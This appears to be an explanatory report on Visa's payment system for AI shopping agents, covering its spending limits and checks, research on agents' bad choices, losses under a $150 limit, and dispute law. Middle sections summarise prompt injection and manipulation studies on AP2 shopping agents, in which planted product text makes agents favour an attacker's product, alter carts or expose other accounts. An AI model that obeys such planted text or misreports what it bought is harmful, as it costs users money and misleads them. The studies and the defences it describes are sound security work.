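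Split shipments show the difficulty. If the socks in the $142.60 order are out of stock, the shop might charge $130 for the shoes now and $12.60 for the socks next week, and neither amount matches the agent's request. The request format allows several transactions, so the agent could have requested two credentials if it had known about the shortage, but shops often discover one only after checkout. A shop that authorizes the full $142.60 once and collects it in parts should have less trouble.

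The check Visa describes takes place at authorization, so it wouldn't catch an amount added at settlement, such as a tip. An agent ordering a $40 meal can request $48 if the user has already decided on an $8 tip. But a restaurant might authorize $40 and add the $8, or much more, when it settles the payment. The credential request has an optional settlement amount, but Visa doesn't explain in the guide whether it compares this with the final charge. The field may exist only for payments that involve two currencies.

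Hotels often authorize more than the price of the room, to cover damage or the minibar. If the agent requests $300 for the room and the hotel tries to authorize $400, Visa should decline the payment. The agent can avoid this by requesting $400, but the user then has to approve $100 more than they expect to spend. If the hotel discovers damage after checkout, the fee would be a separate, merchant-initiated charge.

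Subscriptions are the most worrying case because the charges can continue indefinitely. An agent might sign the user up for a $15 monthly service under an instruction that lasts a week. Only the first payment would need a cryptogram. The optional recurrence field in the instruction suggests Visa has planned for repeated payments, but Visa doesn't explain how it checks the later ones. If it doesn't check them, the service could keep charging long after the instruction expires.

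Cancelling the instruction might not stop the charges either. CyberSource describes cancellation as a way to abandon a purchase before the agent has used its credentials. Basis Theory tells developers to contact its support team about recurring payments. Until Visa publishes clearer rules, agent builders would be wise to let users sign up for subscriptions themselves.

### Cards from other networks

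Visa has published no equivalent description of these checks for non-Visa cards. Its developer product page, *Intelligent Commerce*, advertises credential retrieval across several payment networks but doesn't explain what happens when an amount or merchant fails to match.

Visa could in principle perform the first check for any card, because the agent's request passes through Visa's platform. The second check is harder to extend, because Visa performs it when an authorization reaches VisaNet, and a Mastercard payment normally travels over Mastercard's network. Mastercard itself would have to enforce the merchant and amount restrictions.

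Basis Theory's documentation offers the most useful public comparison. It describes the company's own connections to the two networks, so Connect may work differently.

| Safeguard | Visa card | Mastercard card |
|---|---|---|
| Network holds the user's mandate | Yes | Yes |
| Cardholder approves before the first credential | Yes | Yes |
| Credential contains single-use data | Yes | Yes |
| Basis Theory sends the merchant's details | When requesting the credential | Earlier, during cardholder verification |
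| Network receives a report of the outcome | Yes | No equivalent |

The difference in when the merchant's details arrive could matter when a user lets the agent choose the shop. With a Visa card, Basis Theory passes on the agent's choice before the payment. With a Mastercard card, it doesn't send that choice when it requests the credential, so Mastercard may have no particular shop to compare with the authorization. Mastercard may have other controls that Basis Theory doesn't describe.

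### Reporting the outcome to Visa

After the payment, the agent sends Visa a transaction confirmation. Visa requires it to include the merchant's name, web address and country, plus the total and currency. According to CyberSource, a confirmation also covers approval codes, tracking details and the products. Basis Theory's older system lets companies report that a payment succeeded, failed or is still pending, and Basis Theory also accepts later reports of refunds, chargebacks and fraud. Visa can use these reports in disputes.

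Developers could easily misread Visa's reply. Visa's guide describes the confirmation as a way to verify that a purchase is complete, and the agent tells the customer that the payment succeeded after a sample reply with the status COMPLETED. CyberSource, however, describes the reply as an acknowledgment that the report has arrived, which is more plausible because the agent itself supplied the information. An agent should rely on the shop's order confirmation or the payment processor's response before telling the user that the shoes are on their way.

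If the report contains the wrong amount or merchant, Visa could notice, because it has its own record of both from the authorization. Visa doesn't say whether it makes this comparison. A false product description would be much harder to detect. If the agent bought a jacket but reported running shoes, the authorization normally wouldn't show the discrepancy, and somebody would have to check the shop's receipt.

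A missing confirmation doesn't stop the payment, which has already happened. Visa's guide lists the confirmation as a required step of a purchase but gives no deadline for sending it or penalty for omitting it. Basis Theory can't supply the missing information from its own records, because each credential keeps the status "created" even after the goods have arrived.

The greater danger is that the agent crashes just after paying, because it may then restart with an approved instruction but no record of the order. It could buy a second pair with a new, valid cryptogram, and Visa might not stop it, because the $150 limit may apply to each payment separately. The developer can avoid this by having the agent check with the shop for an existing order before it tries again.

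## When a purchase passes every check and is still wrong

Suppose the agent buys the wrong running shoes from shop A for $142.60. The total is under the $150 limit, the shop charges what the agent requested, the instruction hasn't expired, and every signature is valid, so Visa has no reason to decline the payment. Its checks compare amounts, merchants, times and signatures. They don't cover the choice of shoes, which the agent's AI model made earlier while reading product pages.

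A model can choose badly because it misreads what the user wants, because it has built-in preferences the user doesn't share, or because a seller's page misleads it. These problems need different remedies. For example, a more detailed request can prevent a misreading but does little against a misleading page.

### Misreading the user

*EComAgentBench* (2026) measured how well agents shop when some of the user's requirements are hidden at the start. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model across the 662 tasks. It succeeded in 65% of plain product searches but 47% of tasks that included something the user wanted to avoid. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52% and 37%, respectively.

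Agents also act on priorities the user never gave them. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for products that were best on two attributes, such as a laptop's weight and battery life, and changed only the order of the attributes in the request. In 45 of 50 runs, the model bought whichever product was best on the first attribute, among those it had inspected. When the researchers reversed the order, it favored the other attribute in 41 of 50 runs. Its stated reason was that the user cared more about the attribute mentioned first, although the request gave both equal weight. Comparing the purchase with the mandate's description wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the lightest laptop and the one with the longest battery life would both seem like reasonable matches.

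### Preferences built into the model

If several products fit the request, the model's own preferences settle the choice. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. GPT-5.4 chose rooms that averaged $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393 on the same tasks. Phi-4 Mini gave more weight to quality, so some of the extra $146 bought higher quality. But if a user hadn't said how much they would pay for quality, the model would have decided for them.

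Even closely related models weigh price against review scores differently. Kireyev estimates that GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more a night for one extra point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $500. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore change what its customers buy, even if their instructions stay the same.

Five small models in the same test barely used the hotel information and picked the first option 88% to 100% of the time. Earlier work found such position effects in larger models too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop. All three favored the top row of products but preferred different columns, and telling a model to ignore position made little difference. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market,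 some models always accepted the first offer they received.

### Marketplaces and sellers that steer the agent

A marketplace can exploit these habits without lying. Li and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces and ran each in two versions with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, countdowns and fees that appear late, but contained no false facts. Across five model families, agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the version with sales techniques.

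GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that comparison, fell from 91.0% to 53.8% at its low reasoning setting. In the general store, sponsored placement alone cut its success from 100% to 63.3%. The researchers also moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48, so the slot changed how they judged the product as well as whether they saw it.

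This seems to contradict Allouah and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to choose products with a "sponsored" tag. But they assigned tags and positions separately, whereas a real sponsored slot usually comes with a good position, and the position may account for most of the slot's effect.

More reasoning helps. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs in the general store despite all eight techniques. In a larger catalog, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, it bought the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral version but in none of the 50 runs with the techniques. In each of those 50 runs, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's stated requirements but wasn't the best option. A payment limit wouldn't have blocked any of these purchases. Li and colleagues call the combination of all eight techniques a stress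 test, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail on real shopping sites.

Individual sellers can influence an agent with the text of their listings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence as a price difference in 113,472 trials. They showed a model two matched products, added a one-sentence cue to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For six types of cue, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when the prices were equal. But the price increase needed to offset the cue ranged from 1.6% for the weakest of the six to 21.4% for the strongest.

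If the strongest cue worked equally well on shoes, an agent would be as likely to buy a $145.68 pair with that cue as a similar $120 pair without it, and a $150 limit would allow either purchase. However, the models were mostly from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may be less susceptible. A true claim that thousands of customers chose a product is also useful information, so an agent that responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

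Other shops cheat outright. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents on pages that added items to the cart or changed the price during the purchase. GPT-5.1 consistently missed the price changes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet violated the benchmark's safety criteria in 90% of the price-change tasks and 27% of the added-item tasks. Both models date from 2025.

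Visa's checks should catch a price increase that comes after the agent has requested a credential. If the shop raises the price earlier, the agent will probably request a credential for the higher total, and only the spending limit can stop the purchase.

### Attacks on agents that use signed approvals

No published test of this kind appears to exist for Visa's system. The closest evidence comes from prompt injection attacks on shopping agents that use Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

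In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran 30 trials:

- In 10 trials without an attack, the agent ranked the products sensibly.
- In 10 trials with instructions hidden in a product description, it ranked the attacker's product first every time. In six of them, the ranking clearly went against the user's constraints.
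- In 10 trials in which a dishonest user tried to obtain other people's data, the agent exposed another account twice.

The signatures remained valid throughout. The study used one model, one shopping task and hand-written attacks, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger study in September, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They tested Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0 with three attacks, each using text that a dishonest merchant controls. They also built a defense called A-VIP, which checks the purchase outside the model.

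| What the merchant's text changes | Model | Trials | Success without the defense | What A-VIP does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looks up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | Blocks the lookup |
| The contents, prices or payee of the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | Blocks the cart |
| Which of the displayed products the agent chooses | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | Asks the user to confirm in some cases |

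These rates apply to a prepared attacker. The researchers rewrote the text over several rounds, which raised the lookup attack's success rate from 32% to 90%.

The attack on product choice is the hardest to block because it uses a false statement about the products instead of an instruction. A model that has learned to ignore commands on web pages may still treat the statement as true. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 41.1%. It worked only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often avoided it by checking the claim with the merchant or declining to recommend the unfamiliar product.

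Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant, which rejected the false statement in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same statement from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in up to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. Shopping agents get most of their product information by fetching web pages, so they most need protection there.

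### What the AP2 defense can and can't catch

A-VIP doesn't let the agent choose the account, so a merchant's text can't make the agent look up somebody else's card. It also records the products and prices the merchant displayed and compares them with the final cart. In the tests, these checks blocked the account and cart attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

The same comparison can't detect a manipulated choice, since the merchant did display the chosen product at that price. It blocked none of the 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind. A-VIP therefore has a separate rule for requests without a budget, which requires the user to confirm any choice more expensive than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

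The rule also interrupts people who want the more expensive product. In 24 such legitimate requests, it triggered a confirmation prompt in all 16 that had no budget and in none of the eight that had one. Louck and colleagues present a stated budget as a way to remove the extra prompts, but it also removes the warning for an attack that stays within the budget. Every Visa mandate includes a maximum amount, so the rule would presumably give no warning if a false claim moved the agent from a $110 pair to a $145 pair under a $150 limit. To guard against this, the agent would have to show the user the cheaper match even when both prices are within budget.

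### Protocol flaws and reasoning flaws

Attacks on payment agents can exploit either the protocol or the model's reasoning. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) calls an attack structural if it can succeed with any model, for example because a server fails to check who is calling, and semantic if its success depends on the model. Louck found 33 structural flaws in three platforms, 14 of them in AP2 version 0.2.0. The protocol's developers can fix such flaws, but a better model can't. In a semantic test, by contrast, some inexpensive models followed planted text 99% to 100% of the time, while several models with stronger safety training never did.

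*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an April survey of research on agent payments, similarly distinguishes the integrity of the agent's decisions from the authorization of its transactions. It identifies 12 ways a failure in one part of a system can cause harm in another, such as planted text that leads to an unwanted payment. The survey mainly covers blockchain and software-to-software payments, so it offers little direct evidence about cards.

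*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) catalogs 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight of them high. Ten of the 48 involve manipulating what the user or agent approves, before or while they sign it. Others, such as stolen keys or the reuse of an old approval, concern the protocol's mechanisms.

One of their demonstrations shows how a user can approve the wrong limit. The user wants a camera for at most $50. Misleading information from the merchant and a weakened check in the agent's software lead the agent to propose an $80 limit with no named payee. The user accepts the agent's explanation and approves the limit, and the merchant charges $80. The protocol enforces the limit correctly, but the charge is still $30 more than the user wanted to spend. The same could happen with a Visa instruction, because the agent's company fills in the amount that the user approves.

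### Which findings apply to Visa

None of these studies tested Visa's system, and Aviv and colleagues leave card networks and issuers out of their analysis, so the success rates don't apply to Visa. Whether an attack would work there depends on what it exploits.

Manipulation of product choice would almost certainly work on an agent with a Visa card, because such an agent reads a merchant's text and chooses for the user, which is all the attack needs. Louck and colleagues repeated the attack on two unrelated agent systems. It succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other, and neither system made the manipulated choice in the control trials.

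The same researchers also tested two limits that resemble Visa's, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount, on manipulated purchases by 27 models. The payee list blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a ceiling set at the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated charges. But all 597 purchases with an unrequested extra passed, because the total hadn't changed. A tight ceiling blocked all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a loose one let them through.

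The table applies these results to Visa. The last column is an inference from Visa's published descriptions.

| Result of the attack | Could it happen to an agent using Visa? | Would Visa's checks stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a worse or more expensive product within the limit | Yes | No |
| The agent buys an unwanted extra within the limit | Yes | No |
| The agent requests more than the limit | Yes | Yes |
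| The shop charges more than the agent requested | Yes | Yes |
| The payment goes to a different merchant | Yes | Yes, unless the agent requested a credential for that merchant |
| The agent uses another customer's card | Yes, if the company's software mixes up accounts | Not reliably |
| Somebody reuses an old payment | Only if Visa's protection against reuse fails | Yes, because the cryptogram works once |

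The exception for redirected payments covers a fake shop that fools the agent, and it matters most when the user leaves the merchant open.

### The worst case under a $150 limit

The following calculation assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's choices and that all of Visa's checks work, including the check on a named merchant. In the looser setup, the user approves $150 for running shoes from any shop. In the tighter setup, the user has seen and approved a pair that costs $142.60 in total at shop A, but the limit is still $150.

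| What goes wrong | Any shop | Shop A, product approved |
|---|---|---|
| A fake shop takes one payment and sends nothing | $150 | $0, or $150 if shop A is the fake |
| A real shop sends the wrong product | $150, minus what the user recovers | The same, but only at shop A |
| An equally good pair was available for $90 | $60 | $52.60, plus up to $7.40 for unwanted extras |
| Ten payments, if the limit covers their total | $150 | $150 |
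| Ten payments, if the limit applies to each | $1,500 | $1,500, all to shop A |

Visa hasn't publicly specified whether the $150 limit applies to the total or to each payment, and this makes the largest difference in the table. If it applies to each payment, the user can lose up to $150 times the number of payments, capped at the card's available credit. These losses can continue until the expiry time unless the issuer's fraud checks stop them sooner.

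Naming the shop mainly protects the user from unknown sellers, because a criminal who sets up a fake shop can't collect anything unless the user approves it. The approved shop can still send the wrong product, but the user knows whom to contact, and an honest shop will often accept a return. The loss may then be $10 in postage instead of the full $150.

Having the user approve the product does little to prevent overpaying. The user sees a suitable pair for $142.60 and has no reason to object, because the agent never showed them the $90 pair. Lowering the limit to the exact total would remove the $7.40 available for extras, but the user would still overpay by $52.60.

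The limit also doesn't prevent losses other than money. A fake shop receives the user's name and address even if it charges only $20. A full refund for the wrong shoes doesn't get a runner the right pair in time for a race on Saturday.

### How well the safeguards contain the damage

The best argument for a system like Visa's is that it doesn't need the agent to be right every time. AP2's designers take the same view in their security documentation, which Louck and colleagues quote. They treat every agent as a potential attacker and argue that enforced limits keep the worst-case harm "strictly bounded." For small purchases this is persuasive. A user who lets an agent spend $20 once on toothpaste can accept an occasional bad choice, and a criminal gains little from attacking that user.

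The argument is weaker for expensive purchases, because a useful limit has to allow a range of prices. A limit also doesn't help with small, repeated losses. An agent that pays $15 too much on each of 40 purchases a year costs its user $600 without coming near any limit.

Asking for approval after the agent has chosen a product catches visible mistakes, such as a jacket instead of shoes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising agents that operate a computer, found that people are less reliable when an error is small or requires checking. Among finished attempts, people and agents together got one of nine wrong on one task, five of ten on another and ten of twelve on a third. Payment approvals are simpler than these tasks, but many participants wanted to do other things while the agent worked. Someone who returns to a single "approve" button may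 not reconstruct how the agent made its choice. Showing two or three rejected products with their prices would make the approval more useful.

Better agents would address the cause of these wrong purchases. Li and colleagues developed a tool that has the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and lets it check before buying whether it has searched enough. In the large catalog where GPT-5.6 Sol had never found the best product, the tool raised its success rate to 80%. When the model was given similar advice in its instructions instead, it succeeded only 13.3% of the time. However, runs in the general store took 2.6 times as long with the tool.

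Users can't easily tell which agents have such protection. Louck and colleagues found that a model's price and general ability didn't predict how well it resisted manipulation. Visa already runs a benchmark of how well models shop, so it could also test registered agents for this resistance and publish the results.

Records can help users recover money after an obvious mistake. If the approved instruction describes running shoes and the shop's receipt lists a jacket, the user has good evidence of an error. But if the agent bought a suitable pair for $142.60 and missed an equally good one for $90, the receipt will match the instruction, and the user may never find out about the cheaper pair.

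## Disputing a purchase the agent should not have made

A user who notices a bad purchase can try to get the money back from the shop, the card issuer or the agent's company. Who ends up paying depends on what went wrong, and four different problems can look the same on a card statement:

- A stranger used the payment token.
- The agent exceeded its instruction, for example by spending $400 under a $150 limit.
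- The agent kept to its instruction but bought the wrong thing.
- The merchant didn't deliver what the agent ordered.

Banks have little experience with complaints about an agent's behavior, and the user is most likely to bear the loss in these cases.

### How a card dispute works

The cardholder starts a dispute by contacting the issuer. The issuer may ask for a detailed explanation, then decides whether the card network's rules let it dispute the payment. If they do, the issuer sends the payment back to the acquirer. According to the June 2024 edition of Visa's dispute guide for merchants, the acquirer investigates and takes the money from the merchant's account if the dispute is valid. The merchant can accept the loss or respond with evidence before a deadline. If the merchant's account is empty, the acquirer must cover the loss.

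The acquirer's responsibility helps a user whose agent bought from a fake shop. Even if the criminals have emptied the shop's account and disappeared, a user with a valid dispute can still get the $150 back.

Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes, each with numbered conditions. "Authorization" here means the issuer's approval of the payment, so a cardholder who says "I never authorized this" is normally making a fraud claim. The table matches the four complaints to the closest conditions, but these matches are inferences because the guide has no condition for agent purchases.

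| Complaint | Closest Visa condition | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger used the token | 10.4, fraud without the physical card | The merchant, or the issuer if liability has shifted |
| The agent exceeded its instruction | No clear match, but 12.5 (incorrect amount) if the shop overcharged | The merchant if it overcharged, otherwise probably the user |
| The agent bought the wrong thing within its instruction | None, unless the shop described the product wrongly (13.3 or 13.5) | The user, minus any refund |
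| The merchant didn't deliver as agreed | 13.1 (not received) or 13.3 (not as described or defective) | The merchant, or its acquirer |

If an agent crashes and orders the same shoes again, the condition for duplicate processing (12.6) probably doesn't apply. The statement shows two identical charges, but the shop received two orders and charged once for each. Condition 13.2, for cancelled recurring payments, could help a user whose agent signed up for an unwanted subscription, but its name suggests the user must cancel the subscription first.

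### Visa's 2026 rules for agent purchases

Visa released rules for agentic payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, says that Visa's public rulebook now requires identity verification under the Visa Intelligent Commerce specifications and use of the token issued for the agent. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents at that point.

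Another law firm's analysis, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), says that Visa's rules require the agent's company to register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect it, and keep records. A company that follows these rules will probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still bring claims against it.

*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." Under that rule, a user could not call a purchase fraud just because software placed the order. It is less clear whether the rule covers a $400 purchase when the cardholder set a $150 limit. The same rules require payment instructions defined by the cardholder, which would offer little protection if the cardholder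 had to pay for whatever the agent did. Visa's rules can't take away consumers' legal rights.

The rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes are not settled. Visa's consulting arm writes that purchases made without a human present still need new liability frameworks. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article from the payment processor Worldpay, describes the division of liability between merchants, issuers and agent platforms as "largely unresolved" beyond straightforward fraud.

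### What US law protects

Federal law treats credit and debit cards differently. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards. The table is based mainly on *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a banking trade group.

| Question | Credit card | Debit card |
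|---|---|---|
| How much can the consumer owe for unauthorized use? | At most $50 | $50 if reported within two business days of discovery, $500 if reported within 60 days, no fixed cap after that |
| Who must prove that the payment was authorized? | The issuer | The bank |
| When might an agent's purchase count as authorized? | When the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | When the consumer gave the agent the means to pay |
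| Does the law let the consumer dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed? | Yes | No equivalent right |

The major card networks voluntarily promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized payments, so the caps matter less than whether an agent's purchase counts as unauthorized.

Suppose an agent with a $150 limit spends $400. The user can argue that they never gave it authority to spend that much, and Regulation E seems to support them, because it defines an unauthorized transfer as one made by someone without actual authority. But the regulation has an exception for consumers who give another person their card or other means of access. They can be responsible even for payments they didn't intend, until they tell the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make payments. A user who stops trusting an agent should therefore notify the bank as well as remove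 the card from the app.

Regulation Z raises the separate problem of apparent authority. This means, roughly, that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to believe the agent could act for the cardholder. An agent with a working payment token may well meet that test, even if the cardholder privately told it to spend less.

Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled", with the user responsible unless the bank knew that the user had revoked permission or failed to follow its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" whether approving an AI agent gives it the kind of authority that Regulation Z describes, even though the association's members would benefit from Goodwin's reading. FBT Gibbons takes a position in between, writing that current interpretation "suggests"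 a wrong purchase may count as authorized under Regulation E.

Visa's design gives users an argument that they wouldn't have if they had typed their card number into a chat. They approved a means of payment worth at most $150 and valid until a certain date. They could say that this is all they gave the agent, and that the companies enforcing the limit should pay if it fails. No court appears to have ruled on this argument yet.

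The law is also unclear about hijacked agents. Under Regulation E, consumers keep their protection when a criminal obtains their means of access through fraud or robbery. In a prompt injection attack, though, the criminal may never obtain the token, because text the criminal planted makes the user's own agent pay.

In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on consumer payments by agents. In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for both regulations, asked for comments on who may access a consumer's financial data as their representative and whether representatives should have a legal duty to act in the consumer's interest. FBT Gibbons points out that neither question settles who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

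There is some support for holding the agent's company responsible. In 2023, the CFPB and three other federal agencies warned that companies' use of automated systems could violate existing law. Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, said that "[c]ompanies must take responsibility for their use of these tools." A company that hides a commission for steering users to a particular shop, for example, might be engaging in a deceptive practice. It would be much harder to hold the company responsible if its agent ordered the wrong shoe size by mistake.

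### The UK and the EU

In the UK, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented in the form they agreed with their payment provider. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), payers usually consent by authenticating, for instance with a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods. The consumer is then ordinarily bound, although the provider must prove that it applied the authentication properly. EU law has a similar idea of consent, because the UK rules implemented an EU directive. This idea is hard to apply when a user approves a general instruction and the agent then finds a product. The problem is already a practical one, since Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases at European merchants on 2 July. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, shoppers in the UK and EU usually have a simpler remedy. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving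 a reason, though they may have to pay for return postage.

### Records that help and hurt the user

Visa says the purchase data that agents send it will make disputes easier to manage. The same data can support or undermine a user's complaint, depending on what the user claims.

| Record | How it can help the user | How others can use it against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approved instruction | Shows that the user asked for size 10.5 | Shows that the user let the agent spend up to $150 |
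| Passkey result | If there is none for a $400 limit, suggests that the user never approved one | Shows that someone unlocked the user's registered device |
| Credential request | Shows that the shop charged more than the agent requested | Shows that the shop charged the requested amount |
| Transaction confirmation | May show that the agent reported a different product | Shows a reported total within the limit |

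If the user tells the issuer that the $142.60 charge is fraud, the issuer could point to the recorded instruction to buy running shoes for up to $150 and the successful passkey check, which would probably end the claim. If the user instead complains to the agent's company that the agent bought the wrong size, the same instruction is the user's best evidence, but only if it includes the size. If the company shortened the request to "running shoes", the agent would appear to have done as it was told.

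An article in Fortune (2026) proposes that the agent's company keep the user's original words alongside the structured limits, and that the user approve the limits before the agent starts. Investigators could then compare the words with the limits to see whether the company had translated the request badly.

Even good records may not reach the person deciding the dispute. TinyFish found no field for the contents of a mandate in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no category of evidence for how an agent interpreted its limits. Visa's rules require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but a confirmation doesn't explain why the agent chose a product, and Visa's required fields for the transaction confirmation don't include the product. Users should keep their own copies of the chat, the approval screen and the shop's receipt, especially for a claim against the agent's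 company, which may take longer than 120 days.

Merchants are getting better tools for fighting false fraud claims. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 program lets them show that a cardholder took part in a purchase the cardholder now calls fraudulent. Since 17 October 2025, US payments that go through Visa Secure have automatically qualified for the program. In April 2026, Visa began letting merchants share this evidence with banks through Order Insight, a service that shows banks the details of a purchase. It is unclear how many agent purchases will qualify, since a payment may not go through Visa Secure when an agent fills in a guest checkout form.

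FBT Gibbons also expects Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to give merchants evidence that is hard to deny. That evidence would show that the agent visited the checkout, but not that the user approved the purchase.

### Wrong-size shoes for $142.60

Suppose the user asked for size 10.5 and a size 10 pair arrives from shop A. The limit was $150 and the shop charged $142.60, so the payment itself was correct. The user should first check the order confirmation to see which size the agent ordered.

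If the agent ordered size 10.5, the shop made the mistake. The user should ask for an exchange or refund and, if the shop refuses, dispute the charge under condition 13.3. A "final sale" policy shouldn't prevent the dispute, because Visa's *Not as Described or Defective Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.3* tells merchants that their return policy "has no bearing" on these disputes. The same condition may apply if the shop listed a UK size without labeling it as UK, since the description would have misled the agent.

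If the agent ordered size 10, the shop sent what was ordered, so the user's best option is the shop's return policy. If the shop keeps the $7.60 shipping fee and the user pays $10 to return the shoes, the mistake costs the user $17.60. If the shop accepts the return but never pays the refund, the user can dispute the charge under condition 13.6 (credit not processed).

A no-returns policy may not protect a merchant if the user never saw it. Visa's *Dispute resolution* page advises merchants to state their policies at the time of the transaction and warns that failing to do so could count against them if the customer tries to return the purchase. When an agent makes the purchase, the policy may have appeared only on a page that the agent read. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium raised a similar question about legally required consumer disclosures, and existing laws don't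 specify whether showing them only to an agent is enough.

If the shop refuses a return and the shoes match the order, the user has a weak case for disputing the charge through the bank. A credit card user could refuse the shoes and rely on the Regulation Z right to dispute goods they haven't accepted. Goodwin warns merchants to expect this from people who dislike what their agent chose, and notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss when the issuer credits the customer. The user might get the money back, but a shop that filled the order correctly would pay for the agent's mistake. Shops that lose many such disputes can face penalties from their payment processors, which would give them a reason to block agents.

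### Asking the agent's company to pay

When an agent makes the mistake, the agent's company is the most logical party to pay. US law doesn't settle these disputes directly, so the outcome depends on the contract, general legal principles and the facts. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every condition the user stated, but the user could argue that it obviously had to be usable too. A runner whose agent bought shoes that don't fit could make the same argument, and would have a stronger case if the instruction named the size.

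The agent's messages to the user also matter. *AI Concierge Services* (2026), an article on travel bookings by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that a traveler who asks for a refundable beachfront room for four may reasonably expect the confirmed booking to have all of those features. If a shopping agent wrote "I ordered your size 10.5 shoes" after ordering size 10, the user should save that message. The company that runs the agent may still blame the shop for unclear product data, and the shop may blame the agent for misreading it.

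Before relying on an agent for expensive purchases, users should check whether its terms promise refunds for the agent's mistakes, what limit they set on those refunds, if any, and how soon the user must report a problem. A promise to help with disputes is much weaker than a promise to pay. For example, Visa's planned role in handling refunds and chargebacks for purchases through OpenAI doesn't by itself mean that either company will pay when ChatGPT picks the wrong shoes.

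The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by registered agents. Visa's public assurance is more limited. One of its executives told PYMNTS that cardholders keep their usual card protections when an agent pays. Those protections don't clearly cover a correctly processed order for the wrong size.

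Without such a promise, suing the company over $142.60 is rarely worthwhile. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions, and participants at its symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims. The user will usually do better to send the company's support team the approved instruction and the shop's receipt and ask for a refund of the $17.60, or of the full price if the shop won't take the shoes back.
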